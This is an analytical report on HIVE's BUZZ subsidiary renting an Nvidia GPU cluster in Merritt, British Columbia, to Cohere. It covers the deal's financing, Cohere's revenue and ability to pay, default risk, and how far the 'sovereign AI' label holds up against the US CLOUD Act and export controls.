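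HIVE's share price has fallen since the Cohere contract was announced on 18 June. According to Parameter, the shares traded near $3.97 before the announcement, after rising 125 per cent in twelve months. A week later they were at $3.79, and by 9 November they were 54 per cent below their pre-announcement price. The contract is unlikely to be the main reason, because in the meantime HIVE had sold more notes and reported two large losses, and shares in other GPU cloud companies had also fallen heavily in October. The low price does not endanger the Cohere cluster, because HIVE has already arranged its funding, but it does make it more expensive for HIVE to fund its part of the next cluster.

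### How two larger miners pay for AI computing

Bitcoin miners have moved into AI partly because a contract for computing offers steadier income than mining. IREN, a larger miner, also buys GPUs and rents them out. NewsBTC's *IREN's Bitcoin Mining Revenue Falls as AI Cloud Sales Nearly Triple* (2026) reports that IREN earned $200 million from its AI cloud and $28 million from mining in its latest quarter. One quarter earlier, the figures were $71 million and $67 million. HIVE still gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from mining, so its finances depend far more on Bitcoin's price than IREN's do.

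IREN's main customer also agreed to pay a larger share in advance. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay IREN about $9.7 billion over five years, with 20 per cent in advance, while HIVE's August customer is paying 10 per cent. HIVE has announced no deposit for the Cohere contract.

Hut 8 has taken a different route, building data centres and leasing them to tenants, who bring their own computers. In June 2026 it sold $4.25 billion of bonds at 6.129 per cent for a site in Texas (Chowdhry, 2026, *Hut 8 Closes $4.25 Billion Investment-Grade Bond Offering*). The rating agency Moody's rated the bonds Baa2, which is investment grade.

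Hut 8's longer repayment period is a bigger advantage than its lower interest rate. At Hut 8's rate of 6.129 per cent, HIVE would save only about $6 million over the three years of its loan. Hut 8's bonds run until 2042 because a building with a power connection can earn rent for decades, while BUZZ has to repay its lender before the GPUs become outdated. HIVE's proposed deal in Boden would be closer to Hut 8's approach, since HIVE would supply the building and power and the tenant would bear the risk of owning the chips.

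## How to judge whether the customer will use and pay for the cluster

BUZZ has to pay its lender about $4.1 million a month, and that money is to come from Cohere's use of the cluster. Cohere's bill is about $73 million a year for three years. After raising billions of dollars in October 2026, it can very probably pay. It is less clear that Cohere will have enough work for 2,304 GPUs. (Amounts are in US dollars unless marked C$.)

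### The bill as a share of Cohere's revenue

In November 2026 Cohere described the deal as a C$309 million partnership with Bell AI Fabric. At about C$1.40 to the US dollar, that equals HIVE's US$220 million. Cohere therefore seems to treat the whole sum as its own expense, whether it pays BUZZ or Bell.

Cohere is a private company and does not publish accounts, so outsiders rely on the ARR it reports to investors. Dina's *'Frontier fatalism'* (2026) reports that ARR grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to the end of September 2026. Cohere gave no amount, but it can be estimated from earlier figures. *Cohere at $150M ARR*, by the investment research firm Sacra, appears to date from autumn 2025, and adding 165 per cent to $150 million gives about $400 million. Sacra also puts ARR at $62 million at the end of 2024 and $240 million in 2025. If growth was steady over that year, ARR was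 about $171 million in September 2025, and adding 165 per cent gives about $450 million a year later.

| Date | Cohere's revenue as a yearly rate | Merritt bill as a share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $70 million | 105% |
| End of 2025 | $240 million | 31% |
| End of September 2026 (estimate) | $400–450 million | 16–18% |

The share should keep falling as Cohere grows, though growth has slowed. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* reports that revenue grew more than 50 per cent a quarter throughout 2025. Growth from $240 million to between $400 million and $450 million over the next three quarters is 19 to 23 per cent a quarter.

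Cohere has a mixed record of meeting its forecasts. In 2023 it told investors that it would have $450 million in revenue in 2024 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere misses revenue forecast as adoption lags expectations*). It has probably only just reached that level, about two years late. But it beat its 2025 target of $200 million.

### Cohere's other computing bills

Early in 2025, Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst said the company could not get enough computing in Canada to train its models, so it used American suppliers such as Google. CoreWeave's data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, was meant to change that. *Strategic Response Fund*, a statement from the federal industry department (ISED), describes Cohere as an anchor tenant, a large customer whose commitment helps justify building a data centre.

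In March 2025, Ottawa settled the terms of its award of up to C$240 million to Cohere. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan* that the money goes towards a C$725 million purchase of computing from CoreWeave. Some Canadian data centre operators objected that public money would help an American rival to build. A senior official replied that Cohere had chosen the supplier, that the deal was likely to be a one-off, and that the programme would probably favour projects with Canadian suppliers in future.

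The table below adds up the three commitments whose size is public. The length of the CoreWeave purchase is not public, so five years is an assumption.

| Supplier | Commitment | Cost to Cohere per year |
|---|---|---|
| BUZZ and Bell, Merritt | $220 million over three years | $73 million |
| Boost Run | $525.6 million over about five years | $105 million |
| CoreWeave, Cambridge | C$725 million, less C$240 million from Ottawa | $69 million |
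| Total | | about $250 million |

The total is 55 to 62 per cent of Cohere's estimated ARR, excluding anything it still buys from Google and Oracle. Cohere also has to pay its staff, so it could hardly cover these bills from current sales alone.

Merritt seems mostly to add to Cohere's other computing rather than replace it. Cohere signed with Boost Run four months after the Merritt deal, which suggests it still wanted more computing. It has also promised to spend at least C$1.7 billion on additional computing in Canada by 2030. Some replacement is likely too, because Canadian customers who now reach Cohere's models through an American cloud could move to Merritt. The Cambridge site was intended partly for training. The June announcements emphasised using Merritt to run finished models for customers, though they also mentioned research.

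### Whether investors' money will last

Cohere has not published its losses or how much cash it has. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in October 2025 that he was aiming for a profit by 2029. The Cohere contract should run from about early 2027 to early 2030, so even on his timetable Cohere would lose money for much of the term. BetaKit reports that Cohere's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product, averages 70 per cent. On $400 million of annual revenue, that leaves $280 million for research, training, sales and administration.

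Investors are making up the difference. Cohere raised $500 million in August 2025 at a valuation of $6.8 billion (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere raises US$500M*), and another $100 million a month later. On 29 October 2026 it announced the first part of its Series E, a much larger share sale with a target of C$7 billion, or about $5 billion (Cohere, 2026). Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, said the first part included "most of it", according to Dina. That implies at least $2.5 billion, and the whole Merritt contract would cost less than 9 per cent of that.

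Cohere may not have all of the $2.5 billion in cash yet. The federal government is paying its part in stages and will check progress on jobs and investment. The German retailer Schwarz Group, which leads the round, promised €500 million in April. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026) calls this "structured financing", a term that often means money with conditions or some features of a loan. If Cohere did have the full amount, it could lose $1 billion a year, over twice its estimated revenue, and the money would still last into 2029.

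The contract is therefore safer for HIVE than it was in June, when Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion in total and had already spent an unknown part of it.

Schwarz's money came with a merger between Cohere and Aleph Alpha, a German AI company in which Schwarz is a major shareholder. According to Futurum Group's *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha*, Aleph Alpha had concluded that it could not compete on models. The two merging companies announced their plan in April 2026 and signed the agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval, as Potter (2026) reported in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*. By late October the purchase was in its final steps. The merger gives Cohere a way into European government and industry, but it also adds Aleph Alpha's costs to Cohere's own.

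If Cohere listed its shares on a stock market, it would have to publish its losses, its cash and its commitments to suppliers, which would answer many of the remaining questions. It would also have to describe any serious legal risk, such as the copyright lawsuit that Forbes, the Toronto Star and other media companies have brought against it. Cohere denies their allegations. Gomez said in October 2025 that a listing might come "soon".

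### Whether public money reaches the contract

None of the C$240 million award is for Merritt, and HIVE is paying for the GPUs with a private loan and notes. But Ottawa's new investment of up to C$1.6 billion goes to Cohere as a whole, and Cohere can spend some of it on rent in Merritt. If the funding round reaches its target, about 23 per cent of the money raised will be public.

The conditions of that investment make Cohere more likely to stay in Merritt. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the C$1.7 billion of computing among them. It is unclear whether the Merritt contract counts towards that sum, since Cohere signed it four months earlier. Cohere does count the contract towards a broader plan to spend more than C$4 billion on research and infrastructure in Canada between 2024 and 2031. Cohere has to report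 to Ottawa on such spending, so giving up the cluster early would be awkward.

Ottawa has not guaranteed Cohere's debts. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney said the government was investing on a "commercial basis". The C$1.6 billion buys about 4.5 per cent of Cohere at its C$35.7 billion valuation, which appears to include the new money. A shareholder with a stake of that size normally has no duty to pay the company's suppliers. Ottawa might still help if Cohere got into trouble, because a collapse would embarrass the government, but a lender could not force it to.

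Bell and Nvidia are investing in the same round, so Cohere will pay for the cluster partly with money from companies that earn revenue from the cluster. This is common in AI, and it means that Cohere's ability to pay and its suppliers' profits depend on the same investment boom.

### What Cohere would run in Merritt

Cohere's main language models are the Command series. The company also makes models that search documents, transcribe speech and translate. North uses such models to do office work. For instance, an agent preparing a briefing for a civil servant might use a search model to find the relevant files and Command to summarise them.

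Cohere's customers can buy the most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which are all much larger companies. According to The Information, companies like Cohere spend less because they do not develop state-of-the-art models. A cheaper model may be good enough for summarising files or searching a bank's records, but the gap in capability matters more for software engineering and for long tasks that an agent has to carry out without help.

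Cohere's main selling point is that customers can run its models in-house. But they can do the same with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and some governments will not want a Chinese model even on their own machines. A Canadian bank that is less worried about this could rent GPUs from BUZZ and run a Chinese model on them without paying Cohere.

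Private installations also create little demand for the Merritt cluster. If a bank runs Command on its own hardware, Cohere earns the fee but does not need any of the 2,304 GPUs. Cohere's gross margin gives a rough idea of how much other business it needs to use the cluster fully. At a 70 per cent margin, Cohere spends 30 cents to deliver each dollar of sales. If all of that went on computing, a cluster costing $73 million a year would support about $244 million of annual sales, which is more than half of Cohere's estimated total.

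Cohere is unlikely to have that much suitable business when the cluster starts. It has customers in many countries, and under the merger plan described by Sacra, the combined company will also offer its systems on Schwarz's own cloud, STACKIT. Merritt will therefore probably be partly idle at first, unless Cohere uses the spare GPUs to train and test models. BUZZ would still be paid under a take-or-pay contract, but Cohere would have little reason to renew if it had paid for idle machines for three years.

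Cohere's growth in customers is probably less encouraging than it looks. It reports 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. That would mean it had only 15 in autumn 2025, paying about $10 million each on average. More likely, Cohere has changed what it counts or is counting the users of one product.

### How much governments will buy

Bell and its partners expect Canadian governments to be a large part of the market for sovereign AI. They argue that ministries and regulated companies hold data they can't send abroad, and that these buyers will want every layer of the system to come from a Canadian supplier. Bell's Mirko Bibic expects large government and corporate customers to ask for "a full sovereign solution". BNN Bloomberg reports that Bell's parent company, BCE, expects about C$2 billion of revenue from AI-powered business services by 2028. That figure also covers consulting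 and cybersecurity, so it is a poor measure of demand for GPUs in Merritt.

Federal policy supports the alliance's case. In its national AI strategy of June 2026, the federal government promised to use its contracts to encourage Canadian AI companies and infrastructure, and it has separately committed to consider Cohere's technology, according to Hemmadi. The government has also had a financial interest in Cohere's success since October.

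These promises are not yet orders. The government's August 2025 partnership with Cohere was an agreement to look for uses of its technology and included no purchase. Ottawa has announced two large sums for Cohere, the C$240 million award and the share purchase of up to C$1.6 billion, but neither is payment for software. On the estimate above, governments would have to buy about C$115 million of Cohere's services a year to fill a third of Merritt.

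There are good reasons to doubt that government departments and businesses will buy from Cohere quickly. Departments usually test new software for a long time before they use it widely. Trade agreements often require Ottawa to let foreign companies compete for large contracts, although it can make exceptions for national security. American cloud companies also have data centres in Canada, which will satisfy departments that only need their data to stay in the country, although foreign law could still apply to that data. Businesses have also been slow to adopt AI. Cohere cites a Statistics Canada figure that only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services in 2025. Cohere reasonably treats this as room for growth, but the remaining businesses will not all adopt AI before the contract ends.

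Readers can follow federal demand in the searchable database where departments publish their contracts worth more than C$10,000. Bell resells North, and its sales would appear under Bell's name, so a search for Cohere alone would miss them. A few contracts of C$20 million a year or more would be real evidence for the alliance's case.

### What BUZZ could do if the payments stopped

BUZZ faces a higher risk of default from Cohere than from the investment-grade customer in its August contract. By S&P's long-run averages, fewer than one in a hundred companies rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade category, default within three years, compared with roughly one in ten rated B, a category typical of businesses with heavy debts or weak profits. Cohere has no public rating. It would probably fall below investment grade because it still loses money, though its new cash makes a default in the first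 two years unlikely.

The August customer's 10 per cent deposit also protects BUZZ, since it equals six months of rent. HIVE has not announced a deposit from Cohere. A 10 per cent deposit from Cohere would be $22 million, or between three and four months of rent.

If Cohere stopped paying after one year, BUZZ would still owe its lender about $90 million. It could offer the whole cluster to another AI company, directly or through Bell, or divide it among smaller customers on its own GPU cloud. The racks can run anyone's models, so a new tenant would need some weeks of preparation but no new hardware. Three months without a tenant would cost BUZZ about $15 million in loan payments and rent, so a 10 per cent deposit would have covered those payments.

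BUZZ would then need a price close to the $3.63 per GPU-hour that Cohere pays. Loan payments and running costs come to about $66 million a year. To cover them, BUZZ would need about $3.26 per GPU-hour from a single tenant that reserved every hour, or about $3.83 if it rented the GPUs out in small lots and sold 85 per cent of the hours. Prices in comparable 2026 contracts range from $3.40 to $4.29, so BUZZ could replace Cohere at today's prices without much loss.

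Prices might be much lower by then, depending on why Cohere had failed. If it had lost its customers to stronger models while demand for computing stayed high, BUZZ could replace it fairly easily. But Cohere depends on investors, who are most likely to stop funding it in a general AI slump. Other young AI companies would cut back at the same time, and rents would fall just when BUZZ needed a new tenant. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. In that case, HIVE could put in more of its own money or let the lender take the GPUs.

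A slump in GPU rents could also tempt a solvent customer to leave. If rents fell to $2 per GPU-hour in 2028, Cohere could save about $33 million a year by moving the same work elsewhere. That would give it good reason to ask for a lower price. BUZZ's answer would depend on the termination clause, which neither company has published. Bell might discourage Cohere from leaving, since Bell owns the building and is also Cohere's shareholder, customer and sales partner.

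## How to test the claim that the system is sovereign

The Cohere cluster will stand in British Columbia, and companies with Canadian roots will run it. American courts could probably still order some of those companies to hand over data, and the cluster depends on Nvidia for chips, spare parts and software. Mirko Bibic's description of the system as "fully sovereign" is therefore too strong. It does reduce one important risk, because no American cloud company could switch it off overnight. (Amounts are in US dollars unless marked C$.)

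### What the partners promise

Bibic told Hemmadi that Bell's alliance had put together a "fully domestic" and "fully sovereign" stack, meaning every layer of technology from the building to the model. In Bell Canada's June announcement, Bell AI Fabric president Michel Richer called the infrastructure "located, operated and governed in Canada". HIVE Digital Technologies promised that the computing infrastructure "will remain entirely within Canadian borders".

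HIVE's promise is the easiest to keep, but it covers only the machines. A company that receives a court order can copy data out of Merritt without moving the machines.

Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, also supported the project in Bell's announcement. He said it would help organisations "strengthen control over data and innovation" and keep jobs and intellectual property in Canada. He did not call the system sovereign in that statement, and his support is not a legal assessment of whether it is.

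### What counts as sovereign

The federal government has several definitions, some much stricter than others. Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing from the department that runs federal computer systems, divides digital sovereignty into three parts:

- data sovereignty, which keeps data under Canadian law and control
- operational sovereignty, which keeps foreign entities from interfering with how services run
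- technological sovereignty, which means not relying too heavily on monopolies or foreign-controlled suppliers

The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) adds the condition that infrastructure should not depend on platforms that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. But the strategy never defines "sovereign", as Excess Copyright's *Canada’s AI Supposed Strategy* (2026) points out, so companies can choose a definition that suits them.

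The strictest official standard comes from Shared Services Canada's *Request for Information*, a notice about planned purchases of sovereign cloud services. Under this standard, data must stay in Canada at all times. Neither the provider nor its ultimate parent may be subject to foreign laws that let another government access the data, or interfere with the service, without Canada's consent.

Academic researchers have concentrated on the hardware. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) assesses how much AI computing a country has on its territory and the nationality of the companies that own the data centres and supply the chips. The Merritt system is on Canadian territory and mostly Canadian-owned, but its chips are American.

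Sovereignty can range from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). It therefore makes sense to judge each layer of the system separately, as RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026) does with a grid of layers and kinds of sovereignty. The table below applies this approach to Merritt.

| Layer | Where it is | Who owns or runs it | How US law could apply | Who could cut it off |
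|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and network | Merritt | Bell | Through Bell's American business | Bell |
| Servers | Merritt | Hypertec builds them; a HIVE subsidiary owns them | Export rules on American parts | Hypertec or Nvidia, for parts |
| Chips | Merritt, but made mainly in Taiwan | Nvidia designs them; a HIVE subsidiary owns them | Export rules | Nvidia or the US government, for replacements |
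| Cloud software | Merritt | BUZZ, using Nvidia's software and open-source programs | Export rules on Nvidia's software | Nvidia, for updates |
| Models | Merritt | Cohere | Through Cohere's American offices | Cohere |
| Operators | Undisclosed | BUZZ and Cohere staff | Through staff or managers in the US | BUZZ or Cohere |
| Owners | Canada, the US and elsewhere | Shareholders of BCE, HIVE and Cohere | Through stock listings and US offices | Controlling shareholders or lenders |

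The ownership is not entirely Canadian. One of Cohere's two headquarters is in San Francisco. Its earlier investors include Oracle, Cisco and the venture arms of AMD and Salesforce, all American, and Nvidia joined the October 2026 round. HIVE trades on Nasdaq as well as in Toronto. It dated its June announcement from Vancouver, but dates many others from San Antonio, Texas, where its executive chairman, Frank Holmes, also runs an investment firm. The American offices and managers matter more legally than the American investment, because minority shareholders cannot normally order a company to open its files.

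The GPUs could also change owners. If HIVE's subsidiary defaulted and the unnamed lender took them, they might then have an American owner, though they would still be in Bell's building.

### How the CLOUD Act works

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, is a US law from 2018. Suppose an American prosecutor in a bribery case wants a memo that a Canadian official drafted with Cohere's software in Merritt. The prosecutor can ask Canada for help under a treaty, in which case Canadian officials review the request and get a Canadian court order if they need one. The CLOUD Act allows the prosecutor to go directly to a company instead, without involving a Canadian court, if four conditions hold:

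1. The company offers communication services, or offers computer storage or processing "to the public". Cloud companies normally qualify.
2. An American court has jurisdiction over the company.
3. The memo is in the company's "possession, custody, or control". If it is, the company must produce it whether it is "within or outside of the United States", under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021).
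4. A judge finds probable cause to believe that a specific crime took place and that the account contains evidence of it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) stresses that the warrant must describe the data and cannot authorise a general search.

The fourth condition protects the contents of a memo. Investigators can get other records, such as the name on an account, with a subpoena or a similar order. The company can also ask the court to cancel or narrow a warrant that conflicts with Canadian law, and the court then weighs the two countries' interests.

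Lawyers disagree most about jurisdiction. A company based in the United States is clearly under US jurisdiction. For a foreign company, American courts look at its "minimum contacts" with the country, such as customers, offices or contracts there. The Justice Department says the US Constitution strictly limits jurisdiction over foreign companies. Appleton's *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) argues that the limits are weak, because in federal cases of this kind a court can add up a company's links with the whole country. On this view, a New York stock listing and some American customers could be enough.

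A company wholly owned and managed in Canada will generally fall outside the CLOUD Act, according to BLG's *Data sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (2026). But Fekete and Salloum (2025), in *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*, warn that the Act may apply to a Canadian provider with American subsidiaries, employees or customers.

A case about the Bank of China suggests that the kind of contact a company has with the United States matters. In 2014 an American appeals court held that the bank's branches in New York did not give courts there general power to demand its records. The lower court later ordered the bank to comply because the bank had used its New York accounts for the payments in dispute. A Canadian company could therefore argue that its American stock listing does not let American courts demand a memo held in Merritt, because the two are unrelated.

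The Act does not define "possession, custody, or control" either. *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) found that courts using the phrase elsewhere consider both a company's legal right to the data and its day-to-day control over it, and that complete control of either kind would probably be enough. American courts took a similar approach in the 1980s, when they ordered the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia to produce records from the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign secrecy laws forbade this, and a court held it in contempt.

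Such orders seem to be very rare for Canadian organisations. Fekete and Salloum knew of no documented case in which a foreign government had obtained a Canadian enterprise's data from a cloud service. Canada uses similar powers itself. An Ontario court recently ordered the French company OVHcloud to disclose data it stored in France, according to ITIF's *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), a sceptical study from a Washington think tank.

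### Applying it to Cohere, BUZZ and Bell

Cohere is the most exposed of the three companies. It has a headquarters in San Francisco, so an American court would probably find jurisdiction easily. Its software also handles the official's instructions and the finished memo, so it is the company most likely to have a readable copy. Cohere could argue that a Canadian part of the company controls the data and that the San Francisco office cannot access it. That argument would be stronger if Cohere actually blocked access from San Francisco, since courts look at practical control as well as company structure.

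**BUZZ** is harder to judge. It rents out processing, so it probably counts as a provider, though it could argue that a cluster reserved for one customer is not a service "to the public". An American prosecutor could also serve an order on HIVE in Texas. HIVE owns all of BUZZ, and a parent company can usually obtain its subsidiary's records. But if Cohere encrypts its disks and keeps the keys, BUZZ can produce only unreadable files and records of how the machines ran.

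**Bell** has the strongest business links with the United States but probably holds the least data from the cluster. Its parent, BCE, is listed in New York and bought Ziply Fiber, an American internet provider, in August 2025 for about C$5 billion. Appleton concludes that BCE is "almost certainly" within American jurisdiction. But in Merritt, Bell supplies space, power and connectivity, so a court order to Bell might produce little more than encrypted traffic. A ministry that buys Cohere's North platform through Bell should check separately whether Bell keeps any of its data.

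As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on Cohere, BUZZ or Bell under the CLOUD Act. The conclusion about Cohere is fairly safe because it has headquarters in San Francisco. The conclusions about BUZZ and Bell depend on unsettled law and on contracts the companies have not published.

The system would probably fail Shared Services Canada's strict standard, because US law could apply to Cohere and to BUZZ's parent company. The same notice sets a narrower test for bidders, who must show that no foreign executive order "or equivalent legal instrument" could compel access or interruption. BUZZ might argue that this means a specific order, not US law in general. Bell could not bid in the planned open competition, because the government intends to limit it to small and medium-sized businesses.

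### How far encryption helps

If a ministry encrypts its files and keeps the only keys, a provider can hand over the files, but the recipient can't read them. As Fekete and Salloum note, the CLOUD Act does not require providers to decrypt data. It also does not forbid them to offer keys that only the customer controls. Encrypting files this way works well for backups and archives.

AI makes this harder because a language model has to work on readable text. While Cohere's model drafts the memo, the text sits unencrypted in the GPUs' memory. Confidential computing can seal off that memory from the people who run the machine. The processor first sends the customer a signed report of the software it is running, and the customer's system releases the key only if the report is correct. Even an administrator with full access to the server should then be unable to read the memo.

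A ministry cannot assume that Merritt supports confidential computing. Nvidia advertises Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB200 rack, as its first system to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. Neither June announcement mentions confidential computing or customer-held keys. Even with it, the customer would still depend on Cohere, whose software runs inside the sealed area, and would have to trust Nvidia's signatures.

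The simplest protection is to keep less data. If Cohere deletes the instructions and the memo as soon as it has delivered the answer, it will have nothing to produce if a warrant arrives a month later. BLG recommends short retention periods for the same reason. A ministry can write a short period into its contract and have an auditor check the logs.

### What an American export ban would do

Export controls limit what technology a company may sell and to whom. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) cites these controls and sanctions as evidence that outsiders can restrict a country's access to computing. American rules can apply to chips, software and technical help, and they can still apply to Nvidia's products after those products leave the United States. A Canadian assembler such as Hypertec therefore cannot avoid the rules by buying the parts in another country.

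Canada has generally had easy access to American AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many of these chips most countries could buy, but it exempted Canada and other close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the limits four months later. Canada kept its access under both policies, but the United States can change its export rules within months.

The cluster's GPUs would keep working if a ban came after delivery, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. But BUZZ would lose access to three things over time.

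The cluster would first run short of spare parts. As a rough guide, Meta's experience with Llama 3 implies about one interruption a day for a cluster of this size. Faults in GPUs or their memory caused about half of Meta's interruptions, so the Cohere cluster would have about 200 such faults a year. If every fault destroyed a GPU, the cluster would lose about 9 per cent of its GPUs a year and still have three-quarters of them after three years. Many faults need only a restart, so the real loss should be smaller. But the GB200's trays hold four GPUs each, so one bad part can put working GPUs out of use until someone repairs the tray. Pumps and network switches also fail.

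BUZZ would also lose software updates. Nvidia supplies the drivers, the firmware built into the chips and much of the software that manages the network. The old versions would keep running, but nobody outside Nvidia could easily fix a newly discovered security flaw in them. Any program that needs a paid licence or regular contact with Nvidia's servers could stop working. BUZZ's scheduling tools, Kubernetes and Slurm, are safer because they are open source. Canadians could maintain them without permission, even though Nvidia bought Slurm's main developer in December 2025.

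The largest loss would be access to new chips. The Cohere contract ends around the start of 2030, and anyone replacing the GPUs after that will need either American permission again or a different supplier. Canada has no factory that can make comparable chips, and according to the national strategy, GPUs are made almost entirely offshore.

A complete American ban on chip sales to Canada seems unlikely while Washington allows sales to other allies, and it would hurt Nvidia. Delays or conditions during a trade dispute seem more plausible. Policy Options (2025) also called an outright American ban on digital services unlikely, but cited Microsoft's withdrawal of services from Russia under European sanctions as an example of what a supplier can do.

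### Is partial control worth having?

Supporters of sovereign AI can accept most of this and still defend the project. An American cloud company could stop serving Canadian ministries the same day Washington ordered it to, whereas if Washington stopped Nvidia from supplying BUZZ, Merritt could run for years while Canada looked for alternatives. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country needs only a small amount of computing under its own control to make its dependence "reversible". Under the federal strategy's similar "build-partner-buy" approach, Canada builds key capabilities itself where possible and buys or shares the rest.

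Control over operations is also useful day to day. A Canadian operator can prioritize Canadian customers when GPUs are scarce, and a Canadian court can enforce a contract against a company whose machines are in British Columbia. BUZZ's staff will learn to run large clusters, and they can later use those skills with another supplier's chips.

Critics reply that the label helps sell American chips. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls this "sovereignty as a service" and quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying "Every country needs sovereign AI." The Cohere contract is an example, since about three-quarters of the revenue HIVE expects from it will go towards equipment built around Nvidia's products. Hypertec keeps some of that money, but probably a small part. AII's *The Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) likewise finds that the market for sovereign computing depends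 on American infrastructure and has no agreed definition of what is being sold.

ITIF also argues that stolen passwords and badly configured systems are a greater danger than American warrants, noting that Chinese-linked hackers compromised at least 20 federal networks over four years. Large American cloud companies spend far more on security than a company such as BUZZ can. ITIF has received funding from large American technology companies, which have an interest in this conclusion, but the difference in spending is hard to dispute. A ministry worried mainly about hackers could reasonably decide that Merritt is the riskier choice.

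The supporters have the better argument about continuity of service, but the critics are right that Merritt offers much less protection from American law than the word "sovereign" implies. Bell and its partners could avoid most of the criticism by calling the system "Canadian-operated", which is accurate and still a selling point.

### Three alternatives for a ministry

A Canadian ministry that wants to use a language model could choose Merritt, use an American cloud provider's data centres in Canada, rent from CoreWeave in Cambridge, Ontario, or buy its own servers.

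| Option | Could a US court order a supplier to disclose data? | If Washington cut off supply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere cluster | Probably, through Cohere | The cluster keeps running, without new parts | New operator, and several companies share responsibility |
| American cloud in Canada | Yes | The service could stop at once | Hard to leave |
| CoreWeave in Cambridge | Yes | The service could stop at once | American control with a narrower range of services |
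| Ministry's own servers | Probably not, if no outside company can reach them | The servers keep running, without new parts | The ministry needs staff, space and backups |

**An American cloud** is the easiest to start using. Ottawa has spent almost C$1.3 billion on services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google since 2021, according to CFJC Today, so many departments already have the accounts and the skills. The Drop Times' *Canada's Federal Cloud Procurement Draws Sovereignty and Lock-In Scrutiny* reports that a federal evaluation found some departments tied to a provider after investing time and money in its tools. Using local data centres does not remove the legal risk that American authorities could obtain the data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French government data would never go to them. But the ministry could choose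 from more models on an American cloud, including Cohere's.

CoreWeave's Cambridge site has much the same legal position, since CoreWeave is American. Ottawa's award to Cohere for using the site nevertheless came from its Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, according to Shared Services Canada. Cohere would handle the data in either place, so moving from Cambridge to Merritt would not remove its exposure to American warrants. The move would replace an American operator with BUZZ, which matters mainly if the ministry fears losing the service.

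A ministry has the most control if it **owns its servers**, although the chips would still come from Nvidia. Shared Services Canada ranks government-owned data centres as the option with "maximum sovereignty". Cohere's Command A runs on two GPUs, so a small installation would be enough for many departments. At Merritt's hardware price of about $71,600 per GPU, two servers with eight GPUs each would cost about $1.1 million. Renting 16 GPUs at the rate BUZZ receives, $3.63 per GPU per hour, would cost about $510,000 a year. Buying costs as much as two and a quarter years of rent, before staff, power and repairs. It makes sense for steady, sensitive work, but not for a department that uses AI heavily for only two weeks a year.

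A ministry should keep secret or defence work on its own machines, and can reasonably use whichever provider is cheapest and most secure for public information. Merritt is best suited to sensitive but unclassified work that must not be interrupted, if Cohere agrees to delete data promptly and keep it away from its American offices.

### What a buyer should ask

A ministry can settle many of the remaining doubts before it signs. It should get the answers in the contract, with a right to audit them:

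- Which company signs the contract, and what offices, staff and customers do that company and its parents have in the United States?
- What does Cohere keep after it has delivered an answer, for how long, and who in San Francisco or New York can read it?
- Who holds the encryption keys, and can anyone at BUZZ or Cohere read text while the GPUs are processing it?
- From which countries can administrators log in? BUZZ says it operates on three continents, so servers in Merritt do not guarantee administrators in Canada.
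- Does traffic between the ministry and Merritt stay in Canada? Appleton notes that a good deal of Canadian internet traffic passes through the United States on its way to another Canadian address.
- Will the provider challenge a foreign order, and tell the ministry about it if the law allows?
- How many spare trays, switches and pumps are in Canada, and which software would stop without contact with Nvidia?
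- What happens to the service and the data if the lender takes the GPUs, or if a foreign company buys HIVE or Cohere?
- Can the ministry move its data and any customised model to another provider, and has anyone tested the move? A Policy Options column, *Canada doesn’t need AI independence. It needs exit plans for critical sectors* (2026), recommends this kind of planning.
- Has an outside body checked the answers? Ottawa assesses cloud companies before they may handle Protected B information, which could cause serious harm if it leaked. The Logic reported that eight companies had agreements at that level and that ThinkOn was the only Canadian one. A provider can also seek verification under a national standard, DGSI's *Framework for Digital Sovereignty* (2023), which its publisher revised in 2026.
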